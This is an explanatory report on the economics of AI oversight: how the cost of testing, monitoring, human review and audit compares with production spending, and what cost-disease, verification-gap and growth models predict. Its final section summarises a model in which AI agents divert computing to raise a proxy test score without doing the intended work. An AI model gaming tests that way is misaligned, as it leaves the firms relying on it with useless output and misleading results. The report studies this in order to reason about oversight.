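# The cost of monitoring and auditing AI systems relative to what they produce

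## What counts as oversight cost, and as a share of what

*Oversight cost* is everything that companies and public bodies spend on checking AI systems, in labour, computing and fees. The checking includes testing a model before release, monitoring it with software while it runs, having employees read some of its output, and an occasional outside audit of the whole arrangement. The *oversight share* is oversight cost divided by total spending on AI activity, including oversight. If that share rises as AI does more work, careful companies will face a growing cost disadvantage against careless ones, whereas a falling share would make thorough checking easier to afford each year.

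*We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose AI agents take on new clients. (An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, calling other software as it goes.) The agents verify identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks. Such a bank has all four kinds of oversight.

Oversight starts with evaluation, in which the developer tests what the model can do and how it behaves, before or around release. A careful bank then runs the model on old applications with known answers, including a few forged ones. Once the agents handle real clients, a runtime monitor checks their inputs, reasoning, actions or outputs and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The monitor is software, often a second AI model. In human review, a compliance officer opens the flagged file and decides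 whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. This is slow, and Srikumar and Nguyen point out that it takes knowledge of the field as well as skill at sorting alerts. An audit is an examination against a stated standard by a party other than the team that built the system. Here an accounting firm might ask for last year's records and retest a sample.

Some costs are hard to classify. Confining an agent to a sealed environment counts as building the system, though a good enclosure reduces the monitoring needed. A clerk who finishes an agent's half-completed form is producing and checking at the same time. In ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, David Menninger of the research firm ISG estimates that 90% of AI-enabled work still involves people, but his figure combines people whom AI assists with people who review and approve its output, and only the reviewing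 belongs in oversight cost. Classification also depends on whose accounts are used. The bank pays for the developer's testing through the price of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write and by which developers charge, so the bank counts that testing as a production cost.

### The unit decides the answer

Suppose the bank opens 100,000 accounts in one year and 400,000 in the next. Staff cost $50 an hour in both years, whether they serve clients or review files, and the price of tokens falls by 90% from the first year to the second. All these figures are invented.

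| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours, production / oversight | 6,000 / 4,000 | 9,000 / 5,000 |
| Billions of tokens, production / oversight | 950 / 50 | 3,800 / 200 |
| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Total spending | $1,500,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Oversight cost | $250,000 | $270,000 |
| Oversight share in staff hours | 40% | 36% |
| Oversight share in computing (tokens) | 5% | 5% |
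| Oversight share in money | 17% | 25% |

The share is flat in computing, lower in labour hours and half as high again in money. Nothing is wrong with the sums. When all staff earn the same wage, the money share is a weighted average of the other two:

$$s_{\text{money}} = w\, s_{\text{hours}} + (1-w)\, s_{\text{tokens}}$$

where *w* is labour's part of total spending. In the example *w* goes from 33% to 64%, because tokens became cheap and people did not. As *w* rises, the average moves towards the labour figure, which is the higher of the two because wages make up a larger part of the cost of checking than of the cost of opening accounts. The money share therefore goes up even though the labour figure itself has gone down. (This is a small case of the cost disease, the rise in the relative cost of an activity whose productivity grows more slowly than that of the rest of the economy.) If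 reviewers earned more than other staff, the money share would be higher still.

Meanwhile, oversight cost per account has fallen from $2.50 to about 68 cents. A manager at this bank could truthfully report both that checking is getting cheaper and that it is taking up more of the budget, so a claim about the oversight share is of little use without a unit.

### What companies pay and what they would need to pay

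The *spent share* is the share that the bank pays for oversight. The *required share* is the share it would have to pay to keep risk at a stated level. The required share depends on whether that level is stated as a count or a rate. If the bank's business has quadrupled, a limit of 50 fraudulent accounts a year is far harder to meet than a limit of one in two thousand, even though the two limits were equal in the first year.

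Accounts can only record the spent share, which is a poor guide to the required share. If the spent share falls from 25% to 15%, new software may have let reviewers close a file in half the time, the bank may have cut its coverage (the fraction of applications it checks), or it may have spent more on its agents without changing the checking at all. The accounts would show the same fall in each case. Distinguishing cheaper checking from less checking requires data on coverage as well as spending, and some measure of how many faults the checks catch, which the bank could get, for instance, by planting forged applications.

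Srikumar and Nguyen describe an apparent gain in the efficiency of checking. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cut the computing overhead of the classifiers that screen its models' outputs from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on what the light check flags. By their account, coverage stayed complete, but the overhead figure alone doesn't show how much the new arrangement misses.

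They also argue that engineering budgets, not the risk of each deployment, currently decide what companies monitor. They offer no survey for this, but if they are right, the spent share mainly reflects what was left in the budget. The required share may also be rising. By their figures, the portion of agents' tools that act directly (editing files, running code, making payments) rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and an agent that can move money needs closer watching than one that summarises meetings. A company that spends less than the required share is engaging in some *unverified deployment*, which means putting AI output to use without a check that its user could rely on. Unverified deployment adds nothing to oversight cost, so a company that drifts into it will see its spent share fall, which looks like an improvement.

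### What each cost grows with

A new model version needs testing once, however many accounts it later opens. A monitor has to read every application it covers. These costs behave so differently under growth that it helps to write them apart. Let *V* be the number of model versions that developers and users test in a year, *N* the number of outputs (here, accounts opened), *k* the number of steps in a task and *F* the number of companies. Oversight cost is then roughly

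$$O = V e + N c\,(a + q h) + N\,b(k) + F g$$

Here *e* is the cost of evaluating one version. In the second term, *c* is coverage, *a* is the cost of one automated check, *h* is the cost of one human review, and *q* is the escalation rate, the fraction of checked items that the first check passes on to a person. A costlier automated check between the first check and the human review would add a term of the same form. The cost of watching the steps of one task is *b*(*k*), and *g* is what a company pays each year, regardless of volume, for the audit, the policies, and the committee that approves new uses.

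Write *P* for spending on production and *p* for production spending per output, so that *P* = *Np*. The oversight share is *O*/(*P* + *O*), which rises and falls with the simpler ratio

$$\frac{O}{P} = \frac{V e + F g}{N p} + \frac{c\,(a + q h) + b(k)}{p}$$

The first fraction, which includes versions and companies, shrinks as total spending on outputs, *Np*, grows. Higher volume alone doesn't shrink it. If a bank opens ten times as many accounts at a tenth of the cost each, *Np* stays the same, and so does the fraction. The second fraction doesn't contain *N*, so volume affects it only by changing the coverage or the escalation rate. Otherwise, it depends on the price of a check relative to the price of an output.

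The evidence for *e* comes from the running costs of benchmarks and the hours that expert testers put in. Measured monitor overheads give *a* and *b*(*k*), while *q* and *h* come from alert queues and reviewers' time per case. Audit fees, evaluators' budgets and legal duties bear on *g*. How much *c* has to change as *N* grows depends partly on sampling statistics and partly on how many errors people will tolerate. The symbols are also less constant than they look. According to ITPro, a system of central boards and manual checks that works for ten AI projects can fail at a hundred, in which case *g* depends on the number of projects and therefore partly on volume.

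The per-step cost needs a closer look because agents take on longer and longer tasks. *The Harness Effect* (2026), a study of what agents cost companies, sets out the bill for an agent that works in turns. At each turn the software around the model sends it the entire transcript so far. If every step adds *m* tokens, *k* steps take

$$m\,(1 + 2 + \dots + k) = \frac{m\,k\,(k+1)}{2}$$

input tokens: 55*m* for ten steps, 5,050*m* for a hundred. Ten times the steps means about 92 times the reading. A monitor that rereads the transcript after every step grows in the same way, so its share of the tokens stays where it is. One that reads each step once needs only *mk* tokens, and its share dwindles as tasks lengthen. In money the advantage is smaller. Developers charge roughly a tenth of the list price for text that the model has recently processed and kept in a cache, and the agent gets that discount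 on most of its rereading, while the monitor that reads everything once gets none of it.

### Revenue, spending and computing as denominators

Revenue is the denominator with the most available figures. Anthropic's come from its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before listing its shares. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) gives the 2025 revenue from that filing, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives revenue for the third quarter of 2026, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI has not made a prospectus public, and its figures reached the press through leaks and investor calls. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from its 2025 accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10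 billion* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) report its latest quarter, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives its run rate.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $4.59 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.57 billion |
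| Latest run rate | about $50 billion (end of November 2026) | about $81 billion (end of October 2026) |

The two revenue columns do not measure quite the same thing. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The larger trouble is that revenue is not spending. In the third quarter OpenAI spent about $21 billion to earn $10 billion, and Anthropic about $17.5 billion to earn $17 billion. If each had put $500 million into oversight, OpenAI's would come to 5% of revenue but 2.4% of spending, and Anthropic's to about 3% of either. (OpenAI's reported loss matches its adjusted margin of −109%, so it may leave out costs that Anthropic's figure includes.)

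A third option is to measure oversight cost as a share of spending on computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Revenue has grown faster. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, reports that computing fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. An oversight budget that stayed a constant share of computing spending would therefore have fallen by almost three quarters as a share of revenue over those twelve months.

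Oversight's share of the cost also depends on which computing is counted. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and that most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A monitor that added 10% to the cost of serving would therefore add less than 3% to the whole bill.

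### How fast the price of an output is falling

The remaining quantity is *p*, production spending per output, and the published series for it differ widely. Epoch AI earlier found that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level chosen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 13-fold a year for AI in general, using the price of completed tasks and the cheapest way to reach each level of performance.

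*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market, not just the cheapest models. Using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built on benchmark scores, it estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval of about 10% to 59%. The entire fall came from better models arriving at similar prices, while the average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly. The constant-capability price index did not fall from January to July 2026.

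The price per token does not determine the price per task, because a model that reasons at length uses many more tokens. Zhu reported in August 2026 that the price per completed task had stopped falling, but withdrew that result in the November revision of the paper. Three versions of the per-task series now give annual log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and every interval includes zero, so Zhu cannot tell whether the price rose or fell. The token counts behind these estimates cover 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier and come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. These estimates cannot be used to test the 13-fold figure.

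Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI trends, observed that the number of tokens models generate per task grew about 100,000-fold over the seven years in which agents went from tasks of seconds to tasks of hours, and asked what the work costs. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, finds that among tasks models complete successfully, the cost relative to a human's does not rise with the length of the task. On that reading, the cost per task is growing because the tasks are getting longer.

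To see how large the disagreement is, suppose a check costs 5 cents on a task that costs $1, so oversight is just under 5% of the combined cost. If the task gets 13 times cheaper in a year and the price of the check stays the same, that share rises to 39%. If the task gets 40% cheaper instead, the share rises to 8%. The assumption of a constant price is more realistic for a human check than for an automated one.

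The money share depends on what buyers actually pay per output, and they keep buying better models. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense platform Ramp, says in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* that businesses keep buying the top models because they have become so cheap. In Ramp's data, token use is growing while spending slows. The choice of model alone can outweigh any trend. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares agents on the same data-analysis tasks at list prices of October 2026. The average task costs $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most 5.5 cents with GLM, a cheap Chinese model. A one-dollar human check would be 11% of the combined cost with GPT-6 Astra and 95% with GLM.

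In its scorecard for the AI age, OpenAI proposes measuring cost per *successful* task. This depends on the price, the computing used and the likelihood of a right result, and for a business it also includes employees' time. But someone has to check which tasks succeeded, so the denominator already depends on some oversight.

### What nobody seems to publish

No company or statistical office appears to publish a regular series on oversight spending. Anthropic's prospectus would be a natural place for such figures, but the main cost lines that Tom's Hardware reports from it are cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. Evaluation presumably falls under research and the monitoring of customers' traffic under cost of revenue, with no separate figure for either. Outsiders can't work out these figures from the computing bill, because Anthropic treats computing as one shared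 resource and does not disclose how it divides it up. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, opens with ten takeaways, none of which is an oversight figure, though the first includes the complaint that the company plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

The two analysts ITPro interviewed, whose firms both sell advice on the subject, treat governance (approvals, testing, audit trails, human review, documentation) as a hidden cost that companies spread over many departments and rarely add up. Menninger of ISG says the largest part has been retrofitting controls to projects that began without them, which can delay a launch by months. Enza Iannopollo of Forrester likewise wants controls in place from the pilot stage. This is plausible and suggests that *g* depends heavily on timing, but few numbers support it. ISG found that about a third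 of 1,200 AI projects were in production, and it expects the average project to cost twice what its owner has already spent. That estimate covers all the remaining work, and governance is an unknown part of it. ITPro guesses that tokens and licences cost more than governance.

The only dollar figure ITPro gives for governance alone is a forecast by the research firm Gartner, which expects companies to buy $275 million worth of AI governance platforms in 2026 and $462 million worth a year later. The 2026 figure is less than 1% of what Anthropic took in over nine months of that year. The forecast covers only software purchases, not reviewers' wages, which may well be most of the cost.

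Eric Syphard, who runs AI work at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, told IT Brew that "more than a handful" of customers had spent more on agents that observe other agents, and on storing the data, than on the original application. These are anecdotes, and they compare a running cost with an up-front cost, which almost any running cost will exceed given enough time.

Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* found that 57% of the organisations surveyed worry that their telemetry, the records that running software produces, costs more than the infrastructure it monitors, according to TechRadar's *Could AI agents be causing surprise bills at your business?*. The survey measured worry rather than spending, and telemetry covers all kinds of computer systems, most of which have nothing to do with AI, so the figure does not show that AI oversight's share of costs is above one half at most of these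 firms. Splunk also sells telemetry software, so it gains from attention to the subject, and TechRadar gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the question. In addition, 55% of the same organisations say that they cannot effectively control their AI costs, which gives reason to doubt that they know the ratio they are worried about.

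## Why checking can take a growing share of cost when production gets cheaper

Nobody publishes a data series on oversight spending, so predictions about oversight's share of cost rely on economic theory, much of which began with research on the performing arts. In 1965, two Princeton economists, William Baumol and William Bowen, asked why performing-arts organisations' costs exceeded their earnings by a growing amount. They attributed the gap to stagnant productivity rather than to lavish productions or greedy unions. An orchestra competes for workers with industries where output per hour keeps rising, so it has to raise wages as they do, but its own output per hour stays the same. As a result, either its ticket prices or its deficit must rise.

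Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned this into a model of a whole economy with two sectors and one input, labour. In the slow sector an hour of work always yields *a* units of output. In the fast sector it yields *b* units at the start, and that figure grows at rate *r*. Both sectors pay the same wage, which starts at *W* and keeps pace with productivity in the fast sector. The cost of one unit is then

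$$C_{\text{slow}} = \frac{W e^{rt}}{a}, \qquad C_{\text{fast}} = \frac{W}{b}$$

The slow sector's product gets more expensive without limit, while the fast sector's stays at the same price. The ratio of the slow sector's unit cost to the fast sector's is (*b*/*a*)*e*^(*rt*). Wages cancel out, so this ratio grows in the same way whatever wages do, as long as both sectors pay the same.

What happens to spending depends on the buyers. If they always divide their money between the two products in the same proportion, the slow sector keeps its share of spending, but its output dwindles relative to the other's, perhaps to nothing. If they insist on the same proportions of the two *products*, labour drains into the slow sector, whose part of the workforce becomes

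$$\frac{L_{\text{slow}}}{L} = \frac{K e^{rt}}{1 + K e^{rt}}$$

where *K* is the starting ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers. This approaches 100%, and the growth of total output approaches zero.

An activity therefore takes a rising share of cost only if its productivity lags behind and buyers keep buying it as its price rises. In Baumol's examples, retailing and higher education kept their customers and absorbed more and more of the country's resources, while stately houses and handmade pottery lost most of their customers. He thought other activities would pass to amateurs, whose work is often a "highly imperfect substitute" for the professional's. Any of these could happen to checking too.

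William Nordhaus tested the argument in 2008 on American industries between 1948 and 2001. Slower productivity growth showed up almost point for point in faster price growth, as the model predicts. Buyers shifted only partly toward the goods that became relatively cheaper. An extra percentage point of yearly productivity growth went with about three quarters of a point of extra output growth. On those figures, spending on an industry whose productivity grows one point faster falls by roughly a quarter of a point a year relative to the slower one. The slow industries gain share, but far more slowly than they would if buyers kept quantities in fixed proportions.

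People also attribute cost increases to the cost disease when they have other causes. American higher education is a standard example. In 2006, Robert Archibald and David Feldman called the cost disease the dominant cause of rising costs there, but in 2014 Robert Martin and Carter Hill attributed only 23% to 32% of the rise to it. A rise in oversight's share of cost wouldn't prove that the cost disease was the cause either, because a new legal duty to check more could also raise that share.

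### A 5% share under four assumptions

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative price changes. Suppose a company combines production and checking at least cost, and that σ is constant. Write *v* for the price of a check and *p*, as before, for production spending per output. The number of checks per output is then proportional to (*v*/*p*)^(−σ). Multiplying by the relative price *v*/*p* gives the ratio of the two bills:

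$$\frac{O}{P} = k\left(\frac{v}{p}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

The starting oversight share determines the constant *k*. If that share is 5%, *O*/*P* starts at 1/19. The example assumes that production gets ten times cheaper each year while the price of a check stays the same.

| σ | Oversight share after one year | After two years | Checks per output after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
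| 0 | 34% | 84% | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 14% | 34% | 32% of the original number | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.01% |

The row for σ = 0 is Baumol's fixed-proportions formula with *K* = 1/19 and productivity growing tenfold a year. A job that costs 95 cents to do and 5 cents to check costs 14.5 cents in total after one year and just under 6 cents after two. By then the buyer is much better off, even though checks make up 84% of the bill. But the savings shrink each year, with the total falling by 86% in the first year, 59% in the second and 14% in the third, and it can never go below 5 cents. A competitor who skips the check starts out 5% cheaper and after two years charges less than a sixth of the price.

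The two right-hand columns matter at least as much as the shares. With σ = 1, oversight stays at 5% of spending, which looks prudent, but checks per output fall by 99% in two years.

If checking gets cheaper at the same rate as production, *v*/*p* stays constant and the share remains 5% for every value of σ. If checking gets five times cheaper a year while production gets ten times cheaper, the relative price of checking doubles each year. With σ = 0, the share then rises to 9.5% after one year and 17% after two. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and estimates of price declines differ so much that the timing is very uncertain. At the 40% annual decline that Zhu estimated for constant capability, the share would take about four and a half years to reach 34%.

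The formula covers two kinds of substitution. A company that spends some of its savings on a better model may need fewer checks to keep risk the same, in which case both the required share and the spent share fall. If customers instead accept less checking because it has become relatively expensive, only the spent share falls. If every output needs its own check of a fixed kind, the required share follows the row for σ = 0.

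No one has measured σ for AI production and AI oversight. If Nordhaus's result were purely a response to price, it would suggest a σ of about 0.75, which gives shares of 9% and 14% in the example. The analogy is loose at best, because his figures describe whole industries whose relative prices moved by a few per cent a year, and the response to a tenfold change may differ.

### Is checking really a slow activity?

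Baumol thought productivity grows slowly in some sectors because of the role labour plays in them. The buyer of an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of labour went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting them. In other activities the labour is itself the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and an attempt to reduce that time would displease the audience. He considered teaching close to this second kind, because parents judge a school by its class sizes.

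In some kinds of checking, labor is only a means to a result, while in others it is part of what the buyer wants. A company that wants the bugs in its software found will happily use a tool that finds them in seconds. A bank whose rules require an officer to consider each refused loan is buying the officer's attention, which nobody can speed up much without changing what the bank gets. The cost disease is a serious worry for this second kind of check. Whether it affects the search for bugs depends on how good the tools become.

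The size of the gap in productivity growth also matters. A reviewer of Baumol and Bowen's 1966 book, *Performing Arts*, suggested that average productivity in the economy may be the wrong comparison for live performance, which is closer to broadcasting, film and recording. For AI oversight, the corresponding comparison is AI production. A profession that doubled its output per hour every ten years would be doing well by ordinary standards, but that growth of 7% a year would have little effect on a price ratio that changes by a multiple.

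Even that 7% would be hard to establish. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a review of the model and the empirical work on it, treats measuring productivity in services as a problem in its own right. The problem is acute in oversight because files closed per hour is easy to count, but a reviewer can double it by skimming.

The cost of human checking also depends on wages. In Baumol's classic account, productive industries bid up wages everywhere. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, argue that this analogy is incomplete for AI, because companies that adopt AI lay off workers, who crowd into services that AI has not changed and push down wages there. If those workers could review AI output, the price of a human check might fall.

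This weakens only one part of the argument. In Baumol's model, wages cancelled out because both sectors ran on labour. AI production runs mainly on computing, so wages do affect the relative price of a check. But if the cost of production fell tenfold, keeping that relative price constant would require reviewers' wages to fall tenfold or their speed to rise tenfold. Ordinary downward pressure on pay would not lower wages nearly that much. Job seekers also push down reviewers' pay only if they can do the work, and a laid-off call-centre worker can't check a structural engineer's calculations.

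### Checks that cost more than the budget

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu start from a similar asymmetry but come to a different prediction: rather than pay ever more for checks, firms skip them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, line up all the tasks in an economy and give each one two costs. The *cost to automate* falls as computing and reusable knowledge accumulate. In the simple version of the model it is *i*/*K*, where *i* ranks tasks by difficulty and *K* stands for computing and knowledge together. The *cost to verify* is

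$$c_H(i) = \frac{w \, t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

Here *w* is the expert's wage. The feedback latency *t*_fb is the time it takes for the outcome to show whether the work was right, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture-capital investment. *S*_nm is the stock of human experience, which lets an expert foresee the outcome.

A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the wage. It checks the result when the cost of checking, *c*_H, is below *B*, the most it is willing to pay for a check. Tasks that meet both conditions make up the "Safe Industrial Zone", and their fraction of all tasks is the *verifiable share*. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall into the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms still deploy AI on these tasks because the high cost of checking does not reduce the profit from selling the output.

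The *measurability gap* is the fraction of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the fraction that people can afford to verify. As computing grows without limit, the first fraction approaches 100%. The second is capped by human capacity to verify, and the formula for that capacity does not include computing, so the gap widens. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is an imperfect gauge. If agents can do 60% of tasks and people can verify 60%, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups, the gap is zero even though half of what the agents do goes unchecked.

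The bank from the previous section illustrates the effect on spending, again with invented figures. In the first year, its agents read 100,000 identity documents at $10 each. A check costs $2 and the bank is willing to pay up to $10, so it checks them all. In the second year, the agents also set credit limits for 100,000 clients, again at $10 each. It takes two years to find out whether a limit was sensible, and a proper check would cost $40, so the bank skips it.

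| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Production spending | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Oversight cost | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Outputs checked | 100% | 50% |
| Oversight share, as spent | 17% | 9% |
| Oversight share, if the bank checked everything | 17% | 68% |

The share of total cost that the bank actually spent on checking almost halved in the same year that the cost of full checking rose to two thirds of the total. Baumol's model with fixed proportions describes the bottom row, and the model of Catalini and colleagues describes the row above it. Someone looking for the cost disease in the bank's accounts would conclude there was none.

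In this model, the firm buys a check whenever its price is below the budget. Within that limit the price doesn't affect the decision, as with σ = 0, so the check's share of the cost rises as production gets cheaper. If the price goes above the budget, the firm stops buying the check and its share drops to zero.

The budget *B* is therefore decisive, and it is an input to the model. If it reflects the damage an error could do, cheaper production doesn't change it. If managers set it as a fraction of production costs, a tenfold fall in those costs cuts the budget tenfold, and firms can no longer afford some checks even though their price hasn't risen. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert checkers in healthcare, finance and defence, where liability or regulation makes failure expensive, and to do without them where the harm is diffuse. They expect the remaining checks to use sampling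 and triage instead of complete coverage.

### Experts who get dearer faster than they get quicker

Catalini and colleagues use "verification cost disease" to mean something narrower than Baumol's cost disease. More experienced experts check faster, but they also charge more. If checking time is inversely proportional to experience *S*, and the wage is proportional to *S*^ζ with ζ above 1, the cost of a check is proportional to *S*^(ζ−1), which rises with experience. With ζ = 1.5, an expert with four times as much experience as a colleague needs a quarter of the time but charges eight times as much per hour, so the check costs twice as much.

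Baumol's argument doesn't require checks to become more expensive in absolute terms. Checking's share of cost reaches 84% even if the price of a check stays at 5 cents. If expert checks do become more expensive, the share rises faster and more of them exceed the budget.

Checking may also become more expensive if people gain less experience. In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work or practising in simulations, and they lose it at a constant rate. In the long run, the stock of experience settles at the total time spent on both divided by the rate of loss. If AI takes over half of the routine work and nobody adds any simulated practice, the stock halves and, by the formula, every check becomes twice as expensive. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". The worry is reasonable for professions that train people on simple cases first.

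These two results conflict as they stand. In the first, the wage rises with experience, so more experience makes a check more expensive. In the second, the wage is fixed and more experience makes a check less expensive. Both results could hold if scarcity sets the wage, so that experts charge more as their number falls. Showing that would require a model of the market for experts, and Catalini and colleagues say that they do not solve for wages.

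### What goes into the model and what comes out

The widening gap follows almost immediately from the way the two costs are set up. Computing lowers the cost to automate, and it is absent from the cost to verify. Total human time is fixed. Given this, the gap has to widen as computing grows, until agents can do every task. The model allows for better monitoring tools, which shorten the feedback latency or make experts more effective, but it has no equation for how fast those tools improve. If they improved as fast as production got cheaper, the conclusion would go away. (Catalini and colleagues distrust AI checkers in particular, because their blind spots may be the same as those of the systems they check.)

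The model's definition of verification adds to the effect. Once a check becomes measurable, as with a program that has to pass a set of automatic tests, it counts in the model as production and no longer as verification. Verification then includes only the checks that nobody has managed to automate, which depend on people. Under this report's definitions, however, automatic tests are oversight, so a company that replaced ten reviewers with a test suite would have made its checking cheaper.

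The formula's weakest part is its treatment of feedback latency. It makes the cost of verification proportional to delay, so, taken literally, verifying an investment that plays out over five years costs about 160 billion times as much as verifying a compiler error that shows up in a millisecond. The justification is that the verifier remains liable for the whole period. Liability is a real cost, but it is closer to an insurance premium than to a reviewer's bill, and it depends on the likelihood and size of the loss as well as the delay. Many checks also don't require waiting for the outcome. An inspector of mortgage files, for example, looks at payslips and valuations that are available on the first day. So the formula probably overstates the cost of checking slow-feedback work, and therefore how much work firms will leave unchecked.

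Volume is missing from the verifiable share. Catalini and colleagues write that checking can't keep up with the number of outputs, which is plausible, but their formula for the verifiable share gives the same answer for a thousand outputs as for a billion. Volume enters only later, in the quantity of output that is both unverified and misaligned (at odds with what people intended):

$$X_A = (1-\tau)(1-s_v)\,L_a$$

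where τ is the degree of alignment, *s*_v the verifiable share and *L*_a the amount of AI labour in use. To hold *X*_A constant while *L*_a grows tenfold, the unverified fraction has to fall to a tenth, say from 50% to 5%, unless alignment improves. They propose to turn this around and let the levels of verification and alignment limit how much AI a firm may deploy.

The production function doesn't support a rising share either. It combines measurable work with the human capacity for steering and verification in Cobb–Douglas form, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1. In competitive markets, each input's share of total cost then stays constant, however cheap the other becomes. Catalini and colleagues chose this form because it is easy to work with. They call the two inputs complements in the sense that more of one makes the other more valuable, but verification's cost share rises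 as measurable work gets cheaper only if σ is below 1.

They also don't estimate any of these quantities from data. They chose the parameter values behind their curves for illustration. Their model helps explain how unverified deployment could grow without showing up in oversight budgets, but it can't be used to estimate how large the unverified part is today or how fast it is growing.

### Bottlenecks in models of growth

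Growth economists have asked a corresponding question about the whole economy: if AI does most tasks almost for free, do the remaining ones take up all the cost? Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this with a growth model that includes AI. In Athey and Scott Morton's summary, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between automated and other goods, how fast the automated ones get cheaper, and what share of tasks can be automated.

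The structure is easiest to see in an equation from Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, a study of when governments could pay for large transfers out of AI profits. Oversight is on its list of slow tasks, along with care and judgement. Output is

$$Y = A\left(\bar{\alpha}^{\,1-\rho} K^{\rho} + (1-\bar{\alpha})^{1-\rho} L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

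where *A* is general efficiency, ᾱ is the fraction of tasks that machines do, *K* is now the capital that does them and *L* is the labour that does the rest. With σ below 1, ρ is negative. More capital then shrinks the first term, and labour's part of income goes up, which is the cost disease again. A higher ᾱ works in the opposite direction, because it moves tasks from people to machines.

The same opposing effects apply to oversight. The share of spending that goes to human checks rises as production gets cheaper, and drops each time software takes over another kind of check. Predicting the share with a bottleneck model therefore requires specifying how fast checks are automated. If computing can do a given check acceptably at any price, that price caps what a human can charge for it, and the cap falls as computing gets cheaper. For the cost disease to continue indefinitely, there must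 be some checks that machines can never do.

Nayebi's central value for σ is 0.66. In the example where checking starts at 5% of cost, its share would rise to 10% after one year and 20% after two. But that value is for substitution among all the tasks in an economy, and there is no particular reason to expect the same elasticity between checks and AI outputs.

The rest of the model is less helpful because of how it represents better AI. The usual method would multiply the capital in automated tasks by a productivity factor. Nayebi rejects this because AI would then look less important where tasks are hard to substitute, but that is Baumol's point. Nayebi instead gives automated tasks a larger share of income as AI improves. This has the strange consequence that better AI lowers total output when capital and labour are held fixed. Nayebi's verbal account of the cost disease is sound, but the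 thresholds calculated from this version of the equation are not evidence for it.

### Would firms buy enough monitoring?

In all these models the firm either minimises its costs or applies a fixed budget. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), by Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, examines the incentive itself. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents whose objective combines profit with a "proxy score", such as the result of a performance test that an agent can pass without doing the work the test was meant to measure. An agent can divert capacity from useful work to raising the score. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely.

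In one extension, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to get credit for code that doesn't do what the firm needs. Verification of intensity *s* multiplies the agent's interest in the score by *e*^(−*s*), at a cost proportional to *s*². Cutting that interest to a quarter of its original level therefore costs four times as much as halving it.

Pinter finds that firms do not necessarily buy too little verification, even though part of the benefit goes to everyone else. When all firms verify more, agents do more useful work, firms compete harder for the same workers, and wages rise, so each owner gets a lower return than they had counted on at the old wage. If there were no common loss, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. But verification also makes the common loss less likely, and which effect is larger depends on the parameters.

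The result changes when firms can move money between AI capacity and verification. Welfare rises if firms jointly shift a little spending from capacity to verification, starting from the amounts they would each choose on their own. Useful output stays about the same because better control makes up for the smaller capacity, while agents divert less and the common loss becomes less likely. So firms in this model can buy enough verification for the AI they have and still spend too small a share on oversight, because they have bought too much AI.

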